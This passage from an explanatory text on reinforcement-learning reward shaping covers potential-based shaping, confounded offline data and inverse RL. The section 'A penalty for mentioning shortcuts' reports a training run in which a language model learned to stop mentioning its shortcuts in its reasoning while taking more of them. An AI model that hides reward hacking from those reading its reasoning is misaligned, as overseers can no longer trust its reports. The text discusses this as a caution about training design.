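The second half of the theorem says that if a shaping reward is not a difference of potentials, there is some task in which it makes a wrong policy optimal. The abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations* qualifies this with "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP", and the lecture notes *Inverse RL* explain that this half assumes the transition probabilities could be anything. A bonus that is not a difference of potentials may therefore be harmless in a particular task, but the designer has no guarantee of this when the task's dynamics are unknown.

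Suppose the floor of the delivery robot's corridor is dry, so every move succeeds, and the robot gets a bonus for each square it moves closer to the desk but no penalty for moving away. From square 3, it can move to the desk and get the task reward of 1 plus the bonus, or step back and forth between squares 2 and 3 forever.

| Bonus | γ | Return for going to the desk | Return for stepping back and forth |
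|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.47 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.42 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 1.1 | 4.97 |

When γ is 0.9, a bonus of 0.1 leaves "always go right" optimal, but tripling the bonus or raising γ to 0.99 makes the robot abandon its deliveries. To know in advance that such a bonus is safe, the designer must know the size of the task reward, the discount factor, and which loops the robot's actions make possible, whereas a potential-based reward requires none of this knowledge.

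### Where a run ends

The cancellation leaves only −Φ(s₀) if the potential is zero in every state where a run can end. Even an uninformative potential can do damage if the designer overlooks this condition.

Suppose the robot can also end a run at once by driving off a ledge beside square 1, which earns no task reward. Suppose γ is 0.9 and every state has a potential of 10, including the desk and the state after the fall. On the dry floor, the robot needs three moves to reach the desk from square 1. Its task return is 0.81 and its shaping total is 0.729 × 10 − 10 = −2.71, which add up to −1.90. If it drives off the ledge, its total is 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, so the ledge is now the better choice. Setting the potential to zero at the desk and after the fall makes both shaping totals −10, and reaching the desk is then better by 0.81, as it is without shaping.

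The theorem still holds here. It treats the end of a run as a state the agent never leaves, where shaping rewards of (γ − 1)Φ continue forever and cancel the remaining potential. Programs usually stop the run when the agent reaches that state, so it never receives these later rewards. The same error can arise when a program treats a time limit as the end of the task, because the agent's return then still includes the potential it had when time ran out.

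### A potential as a first guess

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, offered another way to understand these rewards. Many learning programs keep a table of Q-values. Each is an estimate of the return the agent will get if it takes a given action in a given state and acts as well as it can afterwards. Q-learning, a standard method, corrects these estimates after each step. If the agent takes action a in state s, receives the reward r and arrives in s′, the error is

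r + γ × (highest Q-value in s′) − Q(s, a),

and the program moves Q(s, a) by a fraction of that error.

Wiewiora compared two such learners. One starts with some table of estimates and receives potential-based shaping rewards. The other receives no shaping rewards, but its starting estimates in each state s are higher by Φ(s). Suppose the first learner's table starts at zero, γ is 0.9, and the potential of each square in the corridor is its number. When the robot moves from square 2 to square 3 without any task reward, the first learner's error is its shaping reward, 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7. The second learner's estimates are 2 in square 2 and 3 in square 3, so its error is also 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7.

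Both learners thus make the same correction. Wiewiora proved by induction that this remains true after any sequence of steps, as long as the two learners have the same experiences. Their Q-value estimates always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Most rules for choosing actions depend only on the differences between the Q-values in the current state. Examples are always taking the highest-valued action, taking it except for occasional random moves, and the Boltzmann rule. Under any such rule, the two learners choose each action with the same probability.

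The result extends to several related algorithms. Wiewiora recommended that designers whose programs use a table of discrete states initialize the table with the potentials and leave the rewards alone. When states vary continuously, as a robot's joint angles do, there is no such table, so shaping may still be useful.

A potential function is therefore a first guess about the value of each state, which the agent corrects through experience. Wiewiora cites earlier results on how the starting estimates affect learning time in tasks where an agent must find a goal. If the estimates are too low, the time to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they are too high and the environment is deterministic, the time grows only polynomially, because the agent tries something new whenever a result is worse than it estimated. A carelessly chosen potential function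 can thus keep an agent from learning a feasible task in any reasonable time, even though the optimal policy remains the same.

The ideal potential is the optimal value function. Every state in the shaped task then has a value of zero under optimal behaviour, and a wrong action brings an immediate expected loss. A designer who knew this function exactly would already have solved the task, so Ng, Harada and Russell tested rough estimates. In one experiment, an agent crossed a square grid from one corner to the opposite corner and received a reward of −1 per step. Each attempted move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. Ng, Harada and Russell reasoned that a step towards the goal makes about 0.8 squares of progress, so they used minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8 as the potential. They also tried half that potential. With either one, the agent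 learned faster than it did without shaping.

In a second grid, the agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal. The potential depended on the number of flags already collected. If the whole task takes about t steps and its five legs are equally long, an agent with n flags has roughly (5 − n − 0.5)/5 × t steps to go, assuming it is halfway along its current leg. The potential is the negative of this estimate, so after two flags it is −t/2. This potential rewards subgoals without giving the agent a reason to collect flags for their own sake.

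The ideal potential can be a bad reward. In the three-state task of Marklund and colleagues, an agent that receives the value of its current state as a reward at every step may linger at the means. If those values are used as a potential instead, the agent gains reward when it enters a promising state, but each further step there adds −(1 − γ)Φ, which is negative as long as Φ is positive.

### Why roboticists often do without the guarantee

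Most successful work on robots has nevertheless used direct shaping, which rewards the agent for being in a desirable state instead of for moving to a better one. Jeon, Heim and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, note that robotics programs often allow only rewards that depend on the current state. They also note that most studies reporting faster learning with potentials used grid worlds or other small systems. To test a larger system, they trained a simulated MIT Humanoid robot to run, with its arms fixed and the program controlling ten leg joints.

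All the agents received a baseline reward for matching commanded speeds and turning rates, with penalties for faults including jerky movement, high torque and falling. One group also received three shaping rewards directly, for an upright body, a height of 0.6 metres, and straight, symmetrical legs. Another group received the same three rewards as differences in potential. Each version ran ten times.

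The potentials sped up learning only marginally, and all three versions ended with similar baseline rewards. The runs with potentials were more consistent, with a final variance of 0.946, compared with 1.905 for direct shaping and 2.025 for the baseline alone. Jeon and colleagues also varied the weight of each shaping reward from a tenth to ten times its usual value. The agents with potentials performed much the same at every weight, but high weights led the agents with direct shaping to sacrifice the baseline reward. Rewarding an upright body did the most harm, because a running body naturally leans and sways.

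With direct shaping, the robot ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the height its designers had chosen by hand. With potential-based shaping, it ran at 0.639 metres and earned a slightly higher baseline reward. The designers' figure was a rough guide to good running, and only direct shaping made the robot stick to it. Direct shaping did, however, match the commanded speeds most closely.

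The potentials changed how the robot ran, although in theory they cannot change which policy is best. Agents trained with only the baseline reward tended to run with their legs turned inward and often fell in fast turns. Both forms of shaping corrected this. Jeon and colleagues suggest that the inward stance helped the robot stay up early in training and then persisted. The potentials evidently led training to a different policy, which is consistent with the theorem because the theorem concerns only the optimal policy.

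There is a further complication. Jeon and colleagues found that learning with γ in the shaping formula was unstable, and cite earlier work by Grześ and Kudenko on how discounting changes the size and even the sign of the shaping reward. The agent that earned 1 per step for standing still is an example. They therefore used Φ(s′) − Φ(s), while still discounting future rewards by 0.99 elsewhere in the program. This gives up the guarantee, but simple algebra reveals how much:

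Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′).

The bracketed term is the form that carries the guarantee. The remaining term directly rewards being in a high-potential state, at one-hundredth of its full weight when γ is 0.99. A reward this small will seldom outweigh the task reward, which may be why the compromise worked well. Jeon and colleagues recommend the potential form wherever possible, mainly because it is easier to tune.

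### Causal knowledge and the two kinds of shaping

Potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged even if the potential lacks causal grounding. The proof uses only addition and cancellation, so it holds whether the potential reflects a cause of success, an effect of it or a coincidence.

The lamp above the desk was lit in every successful delivery. Suppose a designer mistakes it for a sign of progress and adds a direct reward of 0.5 for every step it is lit. If the robot can switch the lamp on from anywhere, it can collect a discounted total of 5, with γ at 0.9, without ever delivering anything. A delivery from square 1 is worth only 0.81, so the robot has no reason to finish one.

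Now suppose the lamp affects only the potential, which is 5 when the lamp is lit and 0 when it is dark or the run has ended. Switching it on gives a reward of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Each later step with the lamp lit gives 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5, and the discounted sum of these penalties is −4.5, so the robot gains nothing overall. Delivering is still the best plan, but the robot may waste many runs flipping the switch before it learns this.

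Causal knowledge helps a designer choose a useful potential, since a state's value depends on what the agent's actions will cause from there. If the designer estimates the potential from records with a hidden confounder, the error may slow learning by steering the agent towards poor actions, but it does not change the optimal policy.

The charge does apply to direct shaping. A direct shaping reward is safe only if the designer knows enough about the task to rule out loops and detours that earn extra reward. This knowledge is causal, because transition probabilities describe what the agent's actions do. Potential-based shaping doesn't require this knowledge, but it can't improve on the task reward. If the task reward is wrong, the policies that are optimal under it remain optimal after shaping. For example, the shopper whose learned reward was 0.5x + 0.5z would still spend its whole budget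 on z, whatever potentials a designer added.

### A penalty for mentioning shortcuts

Designers sometimes add a reward or penalty to change the optimal behaviour, which potential-based shaping cannot do. A recent example is a penalty for taking shortcuts, meaning ways to get a good grade without properly doing the task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which this penalty accidentally applied to the reasoning that the language model wrote out before answering. The model could then avoid some of the penalty by not mentioning its shortcuts.

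During training, the frequency of words associated with such shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026) also reports that signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. If those signs are a fair measure of how many shortcuts the model took, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. Someone who judged the run only by the model's reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

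Mentioning a shortcut is a spurious feature because it predicts that the model took one, but deleting the words leaves the shortcut in place. In a similar run at Google, the penalty was computed without the reasoning, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models. Google cites it as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

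Turning the penalty into a difference of potentials would have removed both the incentive to hide shortcuts and any incentive to stop taking them. To discourage shortcuts, a designer must penalize the shortcut itself or a sign of it that the model cannot remove while still taking the shortcut. Choosing such a sign is a causal question, because it requires knowing what the model could change without giving up the shortcut.

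## Shaping rewards computed from confounded data

A designer rarely knows the ideal potential, which is the optimal value of each state, and estimating it by hand takes expertise. For many tasks, however, a program can estimate these values from existing records of people or programs at work. The estimates go wrong if the recorded agent reacted to something the records omit. For example, a courier might take a short cut only when its floor is dry. If the records omit the floor's condition, the short cut looks safe, and a robot that cannot sense water will take it and slip.

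### A decision process with a hidden cause

Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*, describe such records with a *confounded Markov decision process*. It has the states, actions and rewards of an ordinary MDP, a fixed number of steps H, and a hidden variable U that takes a new random value at every step. Three functions generate the records:

- The demonstrator's policy sets the action from the state and U.
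- The reward function sets the reward from the state, the action and U.
- The transition function sets the next state from the state, the action and U.

The learner never observes U, so its policy depends only on the state. When the learner acts, this policy replaces the demonstrator's, and the other two functions stay the same. The learner's average result for an action then covers every value of U, while the recorded average covers only the values at which the demonstrator chose that action.

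The values of U at different steps are independent of each other. This is true of gusts of wind but not of a courier's experience, which lasts from one step to the next.

### The walking robot

Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with a robot that has to walk ten positions to a goal. At each move it is either stable or unstable, and it can take a small or big step.

- From a stable position, a small step moves the robot forward and keeps it stable. A big step leaves it in place and makes it unstable.
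- From an unstable position, a hidden coin toss decides which size of step is right. The right size moves the robot forward, makes it stable and earns 1. The wrong size leaves it unstable and costs 1.

The paper's formula gives a reward of 1 for a small step from a stable position. But its published values match a reward of 0.5 for these steps, except the one that reaches the goal, which earns 1.

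A robot that cannot see the coin should stay stable and take small steps. From a stable start, it earns 9 × 0.5 + 1 = 5.5. From an unstable start, it has to guess. On average it guesses wrong once before it guesses right, so the guesses earn nothing overall. It is then stable with nine positions to go, and earns 8 × 0.5 + 1 = 5.0 from there. Stability is therefore worth 0.5.

Now suppose the records come from a competent walker that can see the coin. It takes a big step whenever it is stable and then recovers with a step of the right size, much as people walk by falling forward and catching themselves. It receives a reward of 1 for each position, for a total of 10 from either start. Its records contain only successful recoveries, so a program that ignores the coin would estimate that instability does not reduce the total reward.

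An incompetent walker always picks the wrong size, so once it is unstable it loses 1 at every step. Its records make stability look harmful:

| Source of the values | Unstable | Stable | Apparent benefit of stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without seeing the coin | 5.0 | 5.5 | +0.5 |
| Competent walker's records | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Incompetent walker's records | −23 | −42 | −19 |

A potential taken from the second row would not encourage the robot to become stable, and one taken from the third would penalise it for doing so.

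The third row is a less clear case of confounding than the second. With the same number of steps left, even the incompetent walker does better from a stable position, because it cannot lose anything on its next step. But it is stable only near the start of a run, when most of its losses are still to come, while its unstable moments are spread over the whole run. The published figures are averages over recorded runs, so they mix these different amounts of remaining time. In a 44-step run, for example, the walker would lose an average of 41.5 from a stable start and 22.5 from its unstable moments. A program that searched the same records for the best action, instead of averaging what the walker earned, would find that small steps from a stable position always earn a reward.

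### Bounding what the other actions could have earned

Li and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the true values rather than the values themselves, which confounded records generally do not determine. Their method goes back to work by Manski in 1989.

Let P(x|s) be the share of records in state s in which the demonstrator chose action x, and let R̃(s, x) be the average reward in those records. In the remaining records the demonstrator did something else, so nobody knows what x would have earned. It cannot have earned more than b, the largest reward the task allows. The true average reward for doing x in s therefore satisfies

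R(s, x) ≤ P(x|s) × R̃(s, x) + P(not x|s) × b.

In Park and Lee's clinic, treatment 0 went to 20% of the patients, and none of them recovered. Its true recovery rate is therefore at most 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Treatment 1 went to the other 80%, of whom 37.5% recovered, so its true rate is at most 0.8 × 0.375 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.5. The true rates, 0.4 and 0.3, are below these limits.

The limits happen to rank the treatments correctly here, but they would be the same, and still valid, at the second clinic, where treatment 1 was better. So they cannot be used to tell which treatment is better, but they keep a program from ruling out treatment 0 because of misleading records.

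In tasks with several steps, the action also affects the next state. For the records in which the demonstrator did not choose x, Li and colleagues assume that x would have led to the best possible next state. Putting both assumptions into the Bellman equation gives their *causal Bellman optimal equation*:

V̄ₕ(s) = max over x of [ P(x|s) × (R̃(s, x) + average of V̄ₕ₊₁ over the recorded next states) + P(not x|s) × (b + highest V̄ₕ₊₁ of any state) ]

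Here h is the step number. V̄ is zero after the last step, and the program works backwards from there. Li and colleagues proved that V̄ is never below the best value an agent can achieve without seeing U. Each set of records gives a valid upper limit, so when there are several sets, the program takes the lowest limit for each state.

An unstable robot has one step left. The competent walker's records contain each step size half the time, always with a reward of 1, so the limit is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. The incompetent walker's records give a limit of 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 1 = 0. The lower of the two limits is 0, which is what a guess earns on average, so including the incompetent walker's failures corrects the overly high limit computed from the competent walker's successes.

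For the start of the walk, Li and colleagues report limits of 9.0 for an unstable robot and 9.5 for a stable one, but a table in their appendix gives 7.6 and 9.3. In both pairs, the limits are above the true values and the stable robot's limit is higher. The limits are loose, however. For example, halfway to the goal, the table gives a limit of 9.1 for a stable robot whose true value is 3.0.

### What the bound assumes

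The method requires a known maximum reward, b, but no information about what U is or how the demonstrator used it. If b is too low, V̄ may fall below the true value. If b is much too high, the limit depends mostly on how rarely the demonstrator chose the action. With b = 10, the clinic's limits would be 8 for treatment 0 and 2.3 for treatment 1, although a recovery rate cannot exceed 1.

The records should also contain every action in every state. If an action never occurs in a state, the equation assigns it the highest possible value, which would make the limit useless, so the published algorithm skips such actions. Skipping them keeps the limits informative, but they may no longer be upper limits. For instance, the competent walker always takes a big step when stable, and this step earns nothing. With one step left, the limit computed from its records for a stable robot would be 0, although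 a small step would earn 0.5.

### Why an upper limit makes a useful potential

Wiewiora proved that a potential acts like a set of starting estimates, so one that is too high encourages the robot to try new actions. With a starting estimate as low as −42, almost any result is better than the estimate, and the robot may keep repeating a poor action.

When the potential is exact, *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends starting with estimates slightly below the true values, which speeds up learning because the first good action then stands out at once. Confounded records do not provide exact values, so Li and colleagues prefer estimates that are too high to ones that are too low.

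They combine the potential with Q-UCB, a form of Q-learning that adds a bonus for actions the agent has rarely tried. Their theorem limits *regret*, the total return an agent loses while learning compared with acting optimally from the start. It assumes that the potential is at least the true value and at most H, the number of steps in a run. Where the potential helps to rule out a bad action early, the limit grows with H⁵ instead of H⁶, a factor of 20 for a 20-step run. Because this is only an upper limit, it does not predict how fast the agent will learn a given task.

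### Windy grids

Li and colleagues tested the method on small grids in which wind can push a moving agent off course. The reward is -0.1 for each step, 0.2 for a coin, and -1 for touching lava, which ends the run. Reaching the goal also ends the run but gives no reward. Unlike the learner, the recorded agents could see the wind.

The empty grid has no lava, and the air is still 60% of the time. A north wind blows 80% of the time in the easy lava grid and 70% of the time in the hard one, and in both only an L-shaped route along the lower left side is safe. One of the recorded agents took the northern route, moving only when the wind dropped. Its records make that route look safe because they omit the wind. The maze has three coins. A learner that cannot see the wind has a good chance of getting one, but the other two are traps.

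Each grid had three sets of records from agents of different quality. For comparison, Li and colleagues used the lowest, highest or average recorded value of each state as the potential. They also tested BCQ, a neural-network method that learns from records, both alone and as a source of potentials. The table gives the share of states in which the learned policy was optimal:

| Method | Empty | Lava, easy | Lava, hard | Maze |
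|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Lowest recorded value | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Average recorded value | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Highest recorded value | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| BCQ alone | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| BCQ as potential | 0.88 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Causal bound | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

In the empty grid, where knowing the wind matters little, the causal bound performed almost the same as the recorded values, and both versions of BCQ did better than both. The causal bound did best in the grids where the wind determines which routes are safe, and its lead was largest in the maze.

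The poor results without shaping are weak evidence about confounding. Li and colleagues explain that ordinary Q-UCB is designed for rewards between 0 and 1 and starts with estimates equal to H, which is far too high for these grids. The other potentials are a fairer comparison. The tests are also small, averaging cumulative regret over only three random seeds.

### Simulated robots with missing sensors

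The equation requires a program to go through every state and action, which is impossible when a robot's joints can take any angle. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (Juliani, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) therefore replaces the equation's parts with approximations. Neural networks estimate how likely the demonstrator was to choose an action and where another action would have led. The program averages over recorded actions instead of taking the best one, considers nearby next states instead of the best state anywhere, and uses the highest recorded reward as b. Each of these three changes can lower the estimate, so it is no longer guaranteed to be an upper limit.

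Juliani and colleagues created confounding by hiding one or more sensor readings that the recorded agents had used. They did this in 18 settings, covering four simulated walking or running robots and two tasks for a robotic hand. All the learners used soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous control. Two of the rival potentials came from CQL, which makes cautious value estimates from records, and T-REX, an IRL method. A further rival used no shaping but had a recurrent network, which can remember earlier readings. The scores below are relative to SAC without shaping:

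| Method | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| CQL potential | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| T-REX potential | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Causal potential | 1.29 | 1.09 |
| Recurrent SAC | 1.93 | 0.89 |

The causal potential beat unshaped SAC in 15 of the 18 settings, but by less than 3% in five of those 15. In one setting, a hopping robot without four of its velocity readings, it scored almost four times as high as unshaped SAC. Without this setting the mean would fall to 1.14, so the median gives a better idea of the typical gain.

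Individual settings varied widely:

| Robot and hidden reading | Nothing hidden | SAC | Causal potential | Recurrent SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, thigh angle | 3,500 | 1,450 | 2,762 | 2,432 |
| Hopper, torso and all joint angles | 3,500 | 304 | 305 | 460 |
| HalfCheetah, forward speed | 12,400 | 896 | 1,103 | 7,939 |
| Walker2D, forward speed | 4,050 | 3,640 | 4,295 | 1,105 |
| Ant, rotation speed of the torso | 4,000 | 3,750 | 2,963 | 1,225 |

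Results often varied widely between runs. With the thigh angle hidden, for example, the standard deviation over five runs was 1,123 for SAC and 836 for the causal potential. Juliani and colleagues found that in the Hopper, the method helped more when the hidden reading was more closely related to future reward, until the robot could no longer do the task without that reading.

The recurrent network's successes suggest that these tests do not quite match the theory. In a confounded MDP, U takes a new value at each step, so an agent can learn nothing about it from the past. But a joint angle changes gradually, so an agent with memory can often infer it from earlier readings. Even so, the recurrent agents learned little in the harder tasks.

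Some of the clearest gains were in learning speed. With its forward speed hidden, the Hopper passed a score of 3,000 after about 400,000 steps with the causal potential and almost 900,000 without it. Its best score was slightly lower with the potential, at 3,183 against 3,321.

### Slower learning or a different policy

The theorem in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* implies that a confounded potential cannot change which policy is optimal. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, checked this for potentials that a language model might get wrong. They tried four potentials in a three-state task, including one with values 10 to 20 times the size of the task's reward, and the same policy was optimal under all four. They conclude that a poor potential "can only slow learning". But they compared the exact returns of all the policies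 and did not train an agent, so they did not measure how much slower learning would be.

A delay can still matter a great deal if training stops before the policy converges. Li and colleagues trained each agent in the lava grids for 20,000 steps, and their table describes the policies at that point. The agents shaped by the recorded values still chose wrongly in many states. Even with the causal bound, the policy was wrong in 10% to 30% of states, although Li and colleagues describe it as optimal at convergence.

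Their paper is inconsistent about the harm. They write in the impact statement that the method "solely serves as an acceleration" for training, but elsewhere they warn that a biased potential "could lead to sub-optimal performance, encouraging undesirable behaviors". The warning is true of an agent whose training stops early, but if applied to one that trains long enough to find the optimal policy, it would contradict the theorem, which they restate for confounded MDPs.

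Both implementations, however, depart from the theorem's conditions. Li and colleagues' algorithm also caps the agent's value estimates at the potential. The stable robot state, for example, has a potential of −42. Its correct value in the shaped task is 5.5 − (−42) = 47.5, but the cap would hold the estimate at −42. Such an error can persist however long the agent trains. Li and colleagues ran the confounded potentials through the same algorithm, so the cap may have caused some of the poor results from those potentials.

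For the robot experiments, Juliani and colleagues' settings list a discount factor of 1 for the shaping formula and 0.99 for the learner. *Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data* (2020) notes that the two must match. As with the running humanoid, the mismatch leaves a small direct reward for being in a high-potential state. The potential was scaled down to a tenth or less, so the effect was probably minor, but a confounded potential could in principle change the optimal policy through this reward.

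All these agents also received the correct task reward during training, so experience could correct a bad potential. An agent that learns the reward itself from demonstrations cannot correct its errors this way.

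## What demonstrations leave undetermined about a reward

An IRL program's only evidence about the reward is the demonstrator's behaviour, and many reward functions would have led to the same behaviour. A reward of zero in every situation makes every policy optimal, so it fits anything a demonstrator does. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) calls the set of all rewards that explain the same behaviour the *feasible set*. How much the optimal policies for these rewards differ depends on how the demonstrator chose actions and where the agent will use the reward.

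### Choosing one reward from many

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* described the feasible set for a demonstrator who always acts optimally. If the reward depends only on the current state, all actions in that state earn the same immediate reward and differ only in where they lead. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the resulting condition: the expected value of the next state must be at least as high under the demonstrator's action as under any other. A reward of zero everywhere makes all values zero, so it meets this condition for any behaviour.

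Ng and Russell suggested avoiding such empty answers by choosing the reward that separates the demonstrator's policy most sharply from the alternatives. This rule gives a definite answer, but the demonstrator's own reward may separate that policy from the alternatives only slightly.

*Apprenticeship learning* aims to match the expert's results. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that its algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert, measured by the expert's own reward, even if it never recovers that reward. The paper assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The expected return is then the same weighted sum of the features' expected totals, so any policy with the expert's totals earns the expert's return, whatever the weights are.

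Suppose a courier averages one delivery, one lift ride and 12 minutes per run, and the true reward gives these weights of 10, 0 and −0.5. The courier's return is 10 − 6 = 4. A robot with the same averages also gets a return of 4, even if its learned reward credits only the lift ride and not the delivery. But in a building where the lift doesn't stop near the desk, the robot has to rely on its learned weights, and it will ride the lift instead of delivering.

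These methods handle human error poorly, because a learner that assumes a perfect demonstrator can rule out the right reward after a single mistake in the records. *Maximum-entropy* methods allow for mistakes. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) credits Ziebart and colleagues (2008) with introducing them. Among the probability distributions that match the demonstrator's average feature totals, the method picks the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that spreads probability most evenly, so that it assumes as little as possible beyond the data. The probability of a run is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward, multiplied by the probability of the chance events in it.

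This formula gives odd results when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a demonstrator can either take a safe option that pays 0 or gamble on a fair coin that pays 2 or −2. The formula gives a weight of 0.5 × e² = 3.69 to a winning gamble, 0.5 × e⁻² = 0.07 to a losing one, and 1 to the safe option. It therefore predicts that the demonstrator will gamble in 79% of runs and win 98% of those gambles, as if the demonstrator nearly always knew in advance how the coin would land.

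*Maximum causal entropy*, a 2010 version, corrects this. It measures the randomness of each action given only the states and actions up to that moment. The demonstrator then judges the gamble by its average payoff of 0 and takes it half the time. "Causal" means only that actions may depend on the past but not on the future. The method does not identify what causes the reward, so if punctual couriers also ride the service lift, it can reward the lift ride, as other methods can.

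### What different demonstrators reveal

Skalse and colleagues worked out exactly which rewards remain possible when a learner has unlimited data and knows how the demonstrator chooses actions:

| Demonstrator | Changes to the reward that leave behaviour the same |
|---|---|
| Optimal, taking every optimal action sometimes | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Boltzmann-rational | Adding potential terms; redistributing reward among next states |
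| Maximum causal entropy | The same two changes |

Optimal behaviour reveals which actions are best but not by how much. If a robot always goes right in a corridor, its reward for reaching the desk could be 1 or 100, and there might or might not be a penalty of 50 for each step left. One can construct a reward that fits the behaviour by first giving each state any value Ψ. Each optimal action then gets the reward that makes its total, including the discounted value of the next state, equal to Ψ. Every other action gets a reward that makes its total less than Ψ, by any amount.

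A noisy demonstrator reveals more than an optimal one because it makes a mistake less often when the mistake loses more reward. If a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator goes right 88% of the time and left 12%, the ratio is about e², so going right is worth 2 more than going left when the noise setting β is 1. Its behaviour also rules out a reward of zero everywhere, under which it would choose both actions equally often. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes the same point about maximum-entropy demonstrators and criticises the common practice of citing constant rewards to suggest that IRL can never identify a reward.

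But the difference of 2 could be an immediate reward, or it could come from reaching a better state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe separating these two as the fundamental challenge of IRL. They proved that for a maximum-entropy demonstrator, any value function v fits the observed behaviour if the reward is

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the next states),

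where π(a|s) is the probability that the demonstrator takes action a in state s, and the noise setting is 1. They also give a simple count that explains this freedom. With 3 states and 2 actions, the reward consists of 6 numbers. The demonstrator's policy supplies only 3, because the two probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The other 3 numbers are free, one for each state.

Setting v to zero everywhere gives the reward log π(a|s), which is −0.13 for going right and −2.13 for going left in the example. An agent with this reward copies the demonstrator. If someone moved the desk to the other end of the corridor, the agent would still go right.

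The free values v act as a potential function. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that potential terms are safe to add to a reward because they don't change which policy is optimal. For the same reason, a learner cannot tell from behaviour whether the demonstrator's reward contains them.

*Redistributing reward among next states* also leaves behaviour the same. It changes the rewards for an action's possible results but keeps their average constant, and a demonstrator who must act before knowing the result cares only about the average.

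This ambiguity matters less if the agent works in the demonstrator's environment. Skalse's doctoral thesis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), shows that for both kinds of noisy demonstrator, every reward that fits the demonstrations ranks all policies correctly in that environment. An optimal demonstrator's behaviour is enough to find an optimal policy there, but it generally doesn't determine how the other policies rank, which matters when training stops short of the optimum.

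### When the environment changes

The main reason to learn a reward instead of copying a policy is to use the reward in new environments. But two rewards that lead to the same optimal policies in one environment can lead to completely different ones in another.

Suppose an action leads to one of two states, each with probability 0.5. One candidate reward pays 1 in either case. Another pays 11 for the first state and −9 for the second. Both average 1, so they predict the same behaviour. The averages separate as soon as the probabilities change:

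| Probability of the first state | Average with rewards 1 and 1 | Average with rewards 11 and −9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 1 | −7 |

If another action always yields 3 and both actions lead to equally good futures, that action is better than the risky one under both rewards in the original environment. When the first state's probability is 0.9, the risky action is better under the second reward.

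Skalse and colleagues proved that this can happen with any change in the transition probabilities. For every state and action whose probabilities changed, one can choose any average reward in the new environment and find a reward function that produces it and still fits the old behaviour. Skalse's thesis gives the example of a slippery grid where each move may veer diagonally. Two reward functions make the agent go right on this grid, but when the floor stops being slippery, one still does and the other makes it go left.

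Even a tiny change in the probabilities is enough, but the rewards may then have to be enormous. If the first state's probability rises only from 0.5 to 0.51, an average of 9 requires rewards of 401 and −399. If the designer knows that rewards lie between −10 and 10, this change can shift the average by at most 0.18. A plausible limit on the size of rewards therefore removes much of the danger from small changes, but not from large ones.

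The theorem also requires rewards that depend on the next state, such as a reward for arriving at the desk. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, there is nothing to redistribute. Potential terms can still make a learned reward fail when the environment changes, as Fu and colleagues point out. Suppose γ is 0.9 and going right leads to a room with a potential of 10. A learned reward may then include a bonus of 9 for going right, which is offset by a penalty when the agent leaves the room. If a renovation makes the same action lead to a room with zero potential, the action still earns the bonus, but no later penalty offsets it.

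Changing the discount factor has a similar effect. In another of Skalse's examples, an agent can reach its destination directly or through an intermediate state. Suppose we add 90 to the reward for entering the intermediate state and subtract 100 from the reward for leaving it. If the demonstrator's γ is 0.9, this makes no difference, because the penalty is discounted to 90. For an agent with a γ of 0.8, the penalty is discounted to 80, so the detour gains 10. With a γ of 0.95, the detour loses 5.

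### Rewards that depend only on the state

Fu and colleagues tried to recover a reward that would still work after the dynamics changed. Their method, adversarial IRL, alternates between training a classifier and training a policy. The classifier learns to distinguish the demonstrator's moves from the policy's. The method converts the classifier's output into a reward and trains the policy on it until the policy's moves are hard to tell from the demonstrator's.

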